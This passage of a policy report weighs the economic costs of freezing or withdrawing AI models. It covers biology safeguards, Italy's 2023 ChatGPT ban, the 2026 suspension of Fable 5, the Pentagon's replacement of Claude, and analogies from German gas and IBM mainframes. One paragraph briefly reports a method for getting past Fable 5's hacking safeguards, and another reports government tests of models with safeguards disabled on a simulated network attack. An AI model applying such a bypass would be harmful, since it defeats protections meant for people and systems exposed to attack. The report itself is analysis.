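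An epidemic of a new virus would be an exception, because a few extra weeks spent designing a vaccine could lead to more deaths within the year. A government could reduce this risk by keeping a model available for emergency vaccine work, but that model might also help someone trying to make the virus more dangerous.

### Limits on dangerous biology

Researchers who develop medicines and people who want to make biological weapons may ask an AI model many of the same questions. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, including work on how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic couldn't tell what the scientist intended. It closed the accounts of a group of researchers because they had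 also hidden where they were and what they were working on.

Safeguards against biological weapons affect drug companies far more than freight brokers or carmakers. In August 2026, Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that this meant Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional drug development. For drug designers, this was much like losing access to the newest model, though other customers could still use it.

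AI companies have tried to reduce the economic cost of restricting models by vetting users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Those on Mythos 5.1 allow life-science work, and only approved organisations can use it. OpenAI has a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, whose first users included Amgen and Moderna. Customers must do legitimate research and have strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* says the company opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. Large drugmakers can meet such conditions fairly easily, but university laboratories and five-person start-ups may find it harder, so vetting could put them at a disadvantage.

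Vetting users of frontier models also fails to cover smaller models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains that a fairly small model trained on the right biological data can design new viruses or toxins. Stanford University and the Arc Institute used genome models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. A freeze based on the computing power used in training, as Barnett proposes, could miss such models. A rule strict enough to cover them could also take away the narrow tools that drug companies would otherwise fall back on. Logistics and manufacturing don't have this problem, because their narrow tools, such as routing programs and weld cameras, don't raise these fears.

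One proposal would limit data instead of models. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers argued in the journal *Science* in February 2026 that governments should restrict access to a small set of new, sensitive pathogen data and leave most biological data open. If the set stayed small, most drug research would continue as before, and the restrictions would mainly affect developers of vaccines and antiviral drugs. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers, concedes that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which datasets are dangerous.

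### Ranking the three sectors

The ranking below assumes a freeze or withdrawal of general-purpose models only, lasting about two years. It is a judgement, based on the evidence above, of the relative harm to each sector and its customers, including later harm to patients.

| Restriction | Highest cost | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Drug discovery | Logistics | Manufacturing |
| Withdrawal | Logistics | Drug discovery | Manufacturing |

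A freeze would hurt drug discovery most, because better models might help with the steps that still fail, such as choosing the right target, and a successful drug can help patients for decades. Logistics companies would miss the chance to automate harder cases, but their current AI agents would still work. Manufacturers could keep improving their narrow models.

Of the three sectors, logistics is the most exposed to a withdrawal of frontier models, because companies would have only hours or days to replace the AI and some may no longer have enough dispatchers. A week-long withdrawal would barely affect drug discovery, since scientists could catch up, but over two years many projects would fall behind. If the government shut down narrow models too, manufacturing would become the most exposed sector, or nearly so, because inspection and scheduling are part of production.

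Better data could change this order. The only figures on staff cuts at logistics dispatch hubs come from a company selling the software, and they don't show how many hubs have made cuts that deep. In manufacturing, there is no figure for how many production lines would stop without a general-purpose model. Drug companies report how much time AI saves them, but not how much of that time they would still save with a two-year-old model or with narrow tools alone.

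The effect of a freeze on drug discovery is the least certain, because it depends on whether AI eventually produces drugs that work more often. Heffernan expects the FDA to decide in early 2027 on zasocitinib, a Takeda drug that the computational chemistry company Schrödinger helped invent. Phase 3 results for rentosertib should provide further evidence around the end of the decade.

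## What happened when access to AI models was cut off

Governments have taken leading AI models away from users at least three times. Italy's privacy regulator cut the country off from ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. In March 2026, the Pentagon began replacing Claude, Anthropic's family of models. That June, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. These cases are better evidence than surveys because they show what users did rather than what they expected to do.

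### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy banned ChatGPT four months after its launch. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traces the ban to a security flaw that had let some users see other people's chat histories. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but on 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. The press had not reported that a ban was coming, so firms had no time to prepare.

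Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the regulator's notice of 12 April, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and keep children out. OpenAI made enough changes for the service to return on 28 April. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, had complained that many companies and start-ups were using ChatGPT, but the conditions for its return covered only privacy and age checks.

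Programmers were among ChatGPT's keenest early users, and many store their code on GitHub, a website that records every public change and when it was made. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used these records to follow more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France.

The researchers compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if output fell by 10% in Italy and by 4% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of six percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. The estimate would be wrong if something else affected output only in Italy that week.

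Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after access was cut off and then recovered. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program packaged for other people to download. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. Their total activity on GitHub did not fall significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. Given the margin of error, the true fall in releases could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

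A programmer can easily put off a release for a few days. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought Italians had spent those two days finding ways around the ban instead of working.

### Why the result changed

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their earlier paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users over four working days on each side of the ban and added Spain to the comparison. Their main measure was whether a programmer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, which happens far more often than a release.

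On this measure, the ban had no significant effect overall. Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 8% more likely to do some productive work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but seem to have closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests).

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was holding beginners back. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users missed the errors 39% of the time. A beginner who pastes in faulty code may spend an afternoon fixing it. Models have become much better at programming since then, so even if this explanation is right, we can't infer much from it about what beginners would lose if access were cut off today.

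The beginners' gain is also less certain than it looks. Testing many outcomes will produce some apparent effects by chance. After Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for this, the rise in beginners' output was no longer significant on the main measure, though the rise in accepted changes remained significant.

The 50% figure came from one of four measures, in one of two groups of programmers. The later paper combines releases with much more common kinds of work, so a drop in releases alone barely changes the combined measure. The first result may still have been real, but it described a small part of what programmers do. Both versions found losses mainly among experienced programmers. In the first, the fall in releases came mainly from people who had joined GitHub before 2016.

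### How users got around the ban

OpenAI recognised Italian users by their internet addresses, which a virtual private network (VPN) hides by sending traffic through another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for VPNs in Italy were 52 points above their estimated normal level on Google's index, which runs from 0 to 100. The increase faded over the next three days, presumably because people had found a VPN that worked. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9% that week.

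Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so a freelance programmer could regain access to ChatGPT more easily than a bank clerk could. Because some people got around the ban, both versions of the study probably understate what a fully enforced ban would have cost. The workarounds lowered the cost of the ban by making it less effective, which would be a bad trade-off if a government were withdrawing a model because it was dangerous.

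### A longer look at the same ban

Four working days is a short time to judge a programmer's output. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including the four weeks of the ban and the four after it. It counted the projects they started, the changes they made to code, and the changes they proposed to other people's projects.

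This count fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Nearly all of the drop seems to have come from novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts. Their output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced programmers showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, but that result only just meets the loosest usual standard of statistical significance.

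| Study | Compared with | Period | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Releases down about 50% among programmers with an affiliation; total activity unchanged |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No overall change in output; beginners up about 8% |
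| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4%; novices down 15.2% |

The two teams contradict each other about beginners, which may be partly because they measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether someone did any work that day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much people did in a week. A beginner who worked on more days but wrote less on each would look better on the first measure and worse on the second. The teams also defined beginners differently, one as the newer half of users and the other as the newest quarter. The longer period that Bonabi and colleagues studied is probably not the whole explanation, because their overall results are similar for the first week alone.

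Of the two measures, the weekly count better reflects the economic loss from a withdrawal, because it tracks the amount of work done rather than the number of days on which someone did any. The novices' losses also fit the case of the Korean student who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT.

It is harder to tell whether programmers adapted as the ban went on. Compared with the week before the ban, output was down about 8% in the first week, 3% in the second, under 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The first three weeks look like adaptation, but output fell again in the fourth, which included Liberation Day, an Italian public holiday that fell on a Tuesday. The study adjusts for public holidays, but not for people who also took the Monday off.

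The studies disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say in the second version of their paper that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither was available in Europe yet, and that Bard arrived in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard, so Bonabi and colleagues are probably right.

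GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completed code as programmers typed, kept working. If many people had switched to it, output should have fallen less on projects in the programming languages it fully supported. Output on those projects fell by 5.2%, compared with 8.5% on projects in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues consider the two figures too similar to suggest much switching. The gap is in the direction that switching would produce, but it is well within the margin of error.

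### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues studied the ban's effect on companies' share prices. They classed firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to generative AI, because ChatGPT could help with many of their employees' tasks. They matched 228 Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Over the four weeks, the exposed Italian firms' shares did about 9% worse than the comparison implied.

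The estimated fall in company value is far larger than a month without a chatbot could explain. Even if the ban had wiped out a whole month's profit, a company worth 15 times its annual profit would have lost less than 0.6% of its value. The estimated fall is about sixteen times as large.

The ban may not explain all of the fall in the exposed firms' share prices. Prices did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had become less confident about AI companies' long-run prospects in Italy, perhaps because of uncertainty over privacy rules. If so, unpredictable regulation caused much of the fall, and a government could reduce this effect by publishing its criteria in advance. Unrelated bad news at two or three of the larger firms could also have affected the result, because the calculation gives larger companies more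 weight.

The team also tested another explanation, that the exposed firms fall behind whenever there is bad news about Italy. That doesn't seem to be the case, because they did no worse than other firms when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022.

The 9% also can't be scaled up into a loss for the whole country, because the Italian stock market overall showed no significant reaction to the ban. Small and young companies lagged by about 7%, which led Bertomeu and colleagues to suggest that the ban protected established firms from newer rivals that were using ChatGPT to catch up.

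Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares analysts studying the same company. They identified analysts based in Italy by the country codes of their phone numbers. During the ban, these analysts were about 11% less likely than those abroad to issue a forecast for a given Italian company in a given month. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that Italian analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text and that forecasts became less accurate. Its abstract does not mention the fall in exposed firms' share prices.

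Both versions also found a wider gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares, whereas He found that the gap narrowed for retail trades during short ChatGPT outages.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

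The government had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

The suspension frustrated customers in cyber security and software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, and many of them were using it to look for software weaknesses before attackers did. Within two days of the suspension, more than a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, had signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from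 defenders.

That argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. Defenders lose little without access to Fable 5 if other public models can find the same flaws. They lose more if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are much better at finding flaws, but then the government also has more reason to worry about a way past the safeguards. Both claims can be true only if the new models are much better in general but not at the tasks in the demonstration.

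Other customers had an easy replacement. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic's older models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, its latest until that week. A firm could go back to Opus 4.8 without finding a new supplier or signing a new contract. Ramp's spending data show that after Fable 5 returned, Opus 4.8 was still much more popular. Customers could also buy GPT-5.5 from OpenAI.

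*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that some businesses had already built the new models into their daily operations, and that their work stopped partway through a task. But three days is too short for a firm to become dependent in ways that are hard to reverse, such as closing a department or forgetting how to do a job. Anyone using Fable 5 on 12 June had been doing the same work some other way on 8 June, usually with an older model.

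For most customers, the suspension was therefore more like a short freeze than a withdrawal, because they lost an improvement and went back to what they had before. The earlier estimate that withdrawing Fable 5 would reduce output by about 0.1% implies a rough cost over 18 days of 0.005% of a year's output, or about $1.5 billion for the United States. The true figure was probably lower, because the estimate uses spending from after the model's return, when more firms had adopted it. However, the estimate leaves out the cost of any break-ins that Mythos could have helped to prevent.

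Security teams are the most likely exception. Anthropic had given a select group an earlier version of Mythos months before, so some teams had time to plan their work around it.

### How the controls were lifted

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

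In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported by 9to5Mac. Anthropic also said it would let federal agencies test new models before release. It planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of methods for bypassing a model's safeguards.

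The government got most of what it could reasonably have wanted from Anthropic, which would explain the quick reversal without any economic pressure. The executives' letter may well have helped, but the reversal doesn't prove that frontier models are already too valuable to restrict. It took officials a single evening to cut off the newest model of a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments no longer dare to restrict AI. They might have hesitated if businesses had relied on the model for three years.

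The government also began to rely more on conditions set before release. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Restricting a model at that stage disrupts much less existing work, because customers who have never used it haven't reorganised around it.

### What allied countries learned

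The order made no exception for allies at first. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey describe how businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. American institutions were the first outside Anthropic to get Mythos 5 back. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight.

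The law forbade Anthropic to serve its customers even though the company had not failed. Most plans for losing a supplier are designed for a supplier that has failed. A European bank that keeps a contract with OpenAI as a backup for Claude is protected if Anthropic goes bankrupt, but it may not be protected from the US government, which could restrict both companies on the same day. Even with two providers, the bank still depends on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models, which leaves few other countries able to build their own models.

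The obvious insurance is an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computers can download and run without its developer's permission. The best ones are now Chinese. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

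| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks completed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than the testers did. The gap is still large, which supports the view that security work depends on frontier models more than most other work does. A country that fell back on Kimi K3 could still draft letters and summarise reports about as well as before, but its security teams might miss flaws that an attacker with a better model would find. China could also stop its companies from releasing such models, though it could not easily recall copies already downloaded.

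Woodward and Rogoyski don't think allied countries depend on frontier models for their defence yet. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as default passwords and outdated software, which governments can fix without a frontier model. They expect the exposure to grow as models improve. Their advice to smaller countries includes negotiating guarantees of access, running open models on computers within their own borders and sharing the cost of larger projects with neighbours.

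If many countries follow that advice, a future US restriction would harm them less because they would have alternatives. It would also be less effective at keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation, if that were its purpose.

### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The Pentagon wanted its contracts to let it use any AI model it bought for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to Kahn. This label required the armed forces to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it on government contracts. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

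The Pentagon had time to prepare, unlike Italian programmers or Fable 5's customers. It set a 180-day phase-out, which would end in early September if counted from the designation.

According to early warnings, recertifying military systems to run on a different model would take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the phase-out allowed, and some staff had already gone back to spreadsheets. In September, officials said about 90% of the move was complete. But the BBC reported that Claude was still in Maven, the system the US military uses to analyse intelligence and identify targets.

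These accounts can be reconciled if some uses take much longer to replace than others. Suppose an organisation uses Claude in 100 places. In 90, staff use it to draft and summarise, and they can switch to a rival's model within weeks. The other ten are certified systems that take 15 months to rebuild and approve. After six months, the organisation can truthfully say it has moved 90% of its uses, but the ten that matter most need another nine months. On the early estimate, the Pentagon's slowest systems would be ready between March and September 2027.

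Both estimates may also be biased, because officials responsible for meeting a deadline benefit from a high figure and people who would have to do the rework benefit from a long estimate. A figure of 90% could mean very different amounts of progress depending on whether it counts users, contracts or computing work. The BBC's report is useful because it concerns a specific, important system.

The return to spreadsheets is more hopeful than it sounds, because staff who can go back to them still know how to do the work, even if it takes them longer.

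If Claude was still in Maven after the deadline, the Pentagon avoided the worst disruption by leaving a supplier it had called a security risk inside one of its most sensitive systems. That would fit, on a small scale, Barnett's prediction that restrictions are weakest where dependence is greatest. The federal agencies that received Mythos 5 in June are another example, since the president had told agencies four months earlier to stop using Anthropic's models.

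But the government objected to the conditions that Anthropic placed on Claude's use. It had not claimed that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe, so a delay of a few months mattered little. Officials who believed a model was helping terrorists make a virus would have had much more reason to switch it off despite the disruption.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Italy, 2023 | Fable 5, 2026 | Pentagon, from March 2026 |
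|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | None | 180 days |
| Length | Four weeks | 18 days | Meant to be lasting |
| How long users had had the model | Four months | Three days for Fable 5; longer for some Mythos users | Long enough to build it into military systems |
| Main substitutes | GitHub Copilot, VPNs, working without AI | Anthropic's older models, rivals' models | Rivals' models, once approved; spreadsheets |
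| Best evidence of the cost | Programmers' output down 6.4% | No direct measurement; probably very small | About 10% of the move unfinished in September |

Advance notice seems to have helped the Pentagon, which kept Claude running while it prepared replacements. The comparison can't show how much it helped, because the cases differ in too many ways. The Pentagon's systems were harder to change than a programmer's habits, and nobody has published figures on how much work its staff lost. The Pentagon's experience suggests that a single deadline works poorly for most users. Six months was probably far longer than people who used Claude to write emails needed, and too short for Maven.

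Having a substitute mattered at least as much to customers as advance notice. Fable 5's customers had no warning, yet most of them could return to Opus 4.8 that evening. Anthropic probably had enough computing power to serve them, since it could run its older models on the chips that had been running Fable 5. If a government withdrew every company's best models at once, customers would still have older models, and the freed chips could be used to run them. If it shut down a whole company, that company's customers would have to turn to rivals, which might not have enough computing power to serve them.

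In each case, a government cut off access to one company's models and left the rest of the market alone. The cases therefore provide evidence about provider dependence, and the suspension of Fable 5 provides a little about frontier dependence. The cases provide much less evidence about technology dependence. Italy came closest to a test of it, because ChatGPT was probably the only general-purpose chatbot most Italians could use. The loss of output there was modest, but Italian firms had only had four months to reorganise around ChatGPT, and hardly any could have dismissed the staff who knew how to work without it.

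## Earlier cases in energy and computing

General-purpose AI models have been in wide use for only about four years, so the bans on them are poor evidence of what happens when an economy gives up a technology it has relied on for decades. Energy and older computer systems provide better evidence. Germany lost its largest gas supplier in the summer of 2022, and British and American phone companies have had to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Coal plants and mainframe computers also show how long a technology can last when nobody forces its users to give it up.

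### Carbon lock-in

Countries often keep burning fossil fuels even where cleaner technology looks cheaper. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, attributed this to a "techno-institutional complex", in which technologies and institutions develop together and increasing returns favour whatever is already in place. For example, a country full of petrol cars has filling stations, mechanics, fuel taxes that help pay for roads, and suburbs that people can reach only by driving. Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In*, add behavioural norms to technologies and institutions as a source of lock-in. They argue that energy is especially prone to lock-in because its infrastructure costs so much and lasts so long.

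Suppose electricity from a coal plant costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, of which 4 cents pays for building the plant and 3 cents for fuel and staff. Wind power at 5 cents would be cheaper than power from a new coal plant, but it might not displace an existing one. The owner has already paid for construction, so it makes sense to keep running the plant as long as its electricity sells for more than 3 cents, perhaps for 40 years.

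"Committed" emissions are those that existing equipment will produce if it runs to the end of its usual life. Tong and colleagues (*Nature*, 2019) estimated them at about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide worldwide. This exceeded the 420 to 580 billion tonnes that, by the estimates they used, the world could still emit with a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The word "committed" is a little misleading, because governments can close plants early if they accept the cost. Semieniuk and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Climate Change*, estimated that a plausible change in expectations about climate policy would eliminate more than $1 trillion of future profits from oil and gas production, a one-off loss equal to about 1% of a year's world output. The owners of oil and gas companies would bear that loss. The estimate doesn't measure the loss to the whole economy, since some of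 those profits come from high prices that customers would no longer pay.

Britain's experience shows that a country can give up coal power quickly once it starts. Coal generated about 40% of the country's electricity in 2012. A carbon tax then made coal less profitable, the government announced in 2015 that it wanted the remaining plants closed by 2025, and the last one shut in September 2024. Most of the plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so their owners lost little by closing them. The cost of the exit is hard to estimate because Britain was also subsidising wind farms and burning more gas for part of that time.

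Unruh (2002) argued that countries may need a push from outside the system to escape carbon lock-in. In Britain, much of the push away from coal came from the government, which suggests that institutions can act against a technology they developed alongside. But Britain had gas plants ready to take over from coal. Petrol cars and gas boilers have been much harder to replace, because millions of households have to make the change themselves.

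### What Germany expected to lose without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia. The gas came through pipelines, and Germany had no terminal of its own for liquefied gas, which arrives by ship. Half of German households heated with gas, and factories used it to make chemicals, glass and paper.

In *What if?* (March 2022), Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues predicted that losing all Russian energy would reduce Germany's output by 0.5% to 3% in the short run. They used the kind of production function described earlier and a larger model of 40 countries and 30 industries that traced how a shortage in one industry would affect the others.

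The forecast depended on how easily Germans could replace gas. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, illustrate this with a 20% cut in an input that makes up 1% of costs. If nothing can replace gas, a fifth of the country's workers and machines are idle, and output falls by 20%. With an elasticity of substitution of only 0.05, output falls by 2.7%.

Nobody knew the true elasticity, so Bachmann and colleagues also used a shortcut that doesn't require it:

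Loss ≈ (s + ½ × rise in s) × ln(1/A)

Here *s* is the share of national spending that goes on gas imports and A is the fraction of those imports that remains. If gas is hard to replace, buyers bid up its price and *s* rises sharply. Bachmann and colleagues assumed that imports would fall by 30% and that the share would rise from 1.2% to 4.8%. The loss is then (1.2% + 1.8%) × 0.357, or about 1%. For the loss to approach 4%, spending on gas would have to reach 20% of national spending, which they thought unreasonable.

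They rounded their highest estimate up from 2.3% to 3% to allow for effects their models left out, such as job losses when worried households stop buying cars.

Moll and colleagues collected rival forecasts that predicted far worse outcomes. These came from the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank), the research institute IMK, the economist Tom Krebs, and the consultancy Prognos.

| Forecast | Background | Predicted loss of output |
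|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues | Academic economists | 0.5–3% |
| Bundesbank | Central bank | 5.1% |
| IMK | Institute financed by trade unions | 6% |
| Krebs | Study paid for by the trade union federation | 8% or 12%, depending on the scenario |
| Prognos | Study paid for by a business association | 12.7% |

Business leaders feared that without gas there would be less glass, and so fewer medicine bottles, and that hospitals would run short of medicine. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work. The government decided to keep buying Russian gas.

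### What happened when the gas stopped

Russia made the decision instead. It reduced the flow through its main pipeline to Germany to 40% in June 2022, then to about 20%, and stopped it at the end of August.

Moll and colleagues compared Germany's gas supply and use in the nine months from July 2022 with the same months in 2019 to 2021. Supplies from Russia fell by an amount equal to 41% of Germany's earlier consumption, while extra imports from other countries, above all Norway, added 33%. Germans also used 20% less gas, and some of what they saved went into storage. Industry cut its use by 26%, and households and small businesses cut theirs by 17%.

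Some firms found substitutes that their industries had called impossible. BASF cut its gas-intensive ammonia production and imported ammonia instead, including from its own plant in the United States. One glassmaker switched a furnace from gas to fuel oil. Production in energy-intensive industries still fell by nearly 20%, but the rest of German industry shrank only slightly, so the feared chain reaction did not happen.

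German output grew by nearly 2% in 2022, but it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Spending on gas rose from about 1% of national spending to about 4%, close to what Bachmann and colleagues had assumed.

These figures don't show how much the cut-off cost, because Germany might have grown faster with Russian gas. Krebs and Weber (2024), in *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?*, estimate that the energy crisis reduced output by about 4% over one year, mainly by interrupting the recovery from the pandemic. They also report that real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since the Second World War. In early 2024, output was 7% below its pre-pandemic trend, which they take as a sign of lasting damage.

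Moll and Schularick helped write the low forecast and Krebs wrote one of the high ones, so both sides were judging their own work. The 4% and the low forecast also measure different things. The 4% covers the whole energy crisis, including inflation and the government's response, while Bachmann and colleagues forecast only the effect of losing Russian supplies. If Krebs and Weber are right, the low forecast may have been somewhat too low. But 4% is only a third of the worst outcome in Krebs's forecast. He and Weber say Germany escaped that outcome because it never ran short of gas that winter.

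Germany avoided a larger loss largely because it could buy gas from other suppliers. The formula that gives a 2.7% loss for a 20% cut in gas use would give a loss of about 25% for a 41% cut, or about 8% with an elasticity of 0.1. The formula is unreliable for cuts this deep, but it shows why the warnings weren't absurd. They would have been much more accurate for a country with no other supplier.

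James Hamilton, an economist who studies oil shocks, makes a similar point in a comment published with the paper by Moll and colleagues. Germany had been re-exporting much of its imported gas to its neighbours, and it offset most of the fall in pipeline imports by exporting less. Those neighbours also used less gas. Europe as a whole outbid other regions for shiploads of liquefied gas, so buyers elsewhere bore some of the cost.

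### Luck, notice and subsidies

Moll and colleagues calculate that warmer weather explains only 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours of gas that Germany saved in 2022 compared with a normal year, or about 13%, although people often attribute Germany's escape to a mild winter. Germany also had some bad luck. French nuclear reactors were out of service, a drought reduced hydroelectric power, and a fire closed a large American plant that liquefied gas for export.

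The months of warning before the final cut-off helped Germany less than one might expect. It imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas after the start of April 2022, and at the end of the following winter it had about 160 terawatt-hours of gas in storage. Without those imports, storage would still have been about a quarter full. This supports Moll and colleagues' claim that Germany could have managed an embargo in April, although gas would probably have cost even more that summer.

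Krebs and Weber give more credit to the state, arguing that it limited the damage by continuing to import Russian gas and by buying replacement supplies at almost any price. These explanations are compatible, since the government helped pay for gas from elsewhere and high prices made firms and households use less.

The government also subsidised energy bills. The German Federal Government's *200 billion euros for economic protective shield* announced a fund that would help pay for a "gas price brake". The brake gave households a subsidy based on their past gas use instead of simply capping the price. If a household normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price rose from 5 cents to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, its bill would rise from €500 to €2,500. The government would pay the difference between 25 cents and 12 cents on 80% of the household's past use, or €1,040, however much gas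 it used now. The household would therefore still save 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it cut, compared with 12 cents under a 12-cent price cap.

Reuters' *Germany's energy price caps cost 18 bln euros through July* reports that the gas and electricity price caps and a one-off payment had cost €22.7 billion by July 2023, or about 0.6% of Germany's annual output. The government had planned to spend about €83 billion on the caps that year, but wholesale gas prices had fallen sharply since the previous summer, which made the subsidy much cheaper. Municipal utilities complained that administering it had taken enormous amounts of staff time and money, according to Clean Energy Wire.

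### IBM mainframes

In the 1960s and 1970s, a large organisation usually ran its payroll, accounts and records on a mainframe, a computer that filled a room. A program written for one maker's machine generally wouldn't run on another's. In private industry, about 90% of IBM's customers bought from IBM again, compared with 60% to 80% for other makers.

Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, tested whether installed machines swayed US government buyers. He reconstructed purchases by federal offices between 1972 and 1983 and analysed more than 550 of them. Under the bidding rules, an office could add the estimated cost of converting its programs to a rival's price. For example, if IBM bid $5 million and a rival bid $4.5 million, a conversion cost of $800,000 would raise the rival's offer to $5.3 million, and IBM would win.

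As expected, federal offices tended to buy computers again from their existing supplier. IBM was a puzzling exception and kept its federal customers less often than its rivals kept theirs. Many people blamed Jack Brooks, a congressman who oversaw computer purchases and reportedly gave IBM's contracts extra scrutiny.

Greenstein found a better explanation in the differences among IBM's own products. Its newer 360 and 370 machines were compatible with each other, so an office that had one could buy a larger one and keep its programs. Offices with the older 1400 series could not upgrade as easily. IBM offered software that let a 360 imitate a 1400, but government auditors advised offices to redesign their systems instead, because the imitation used the new machine inefficiently.

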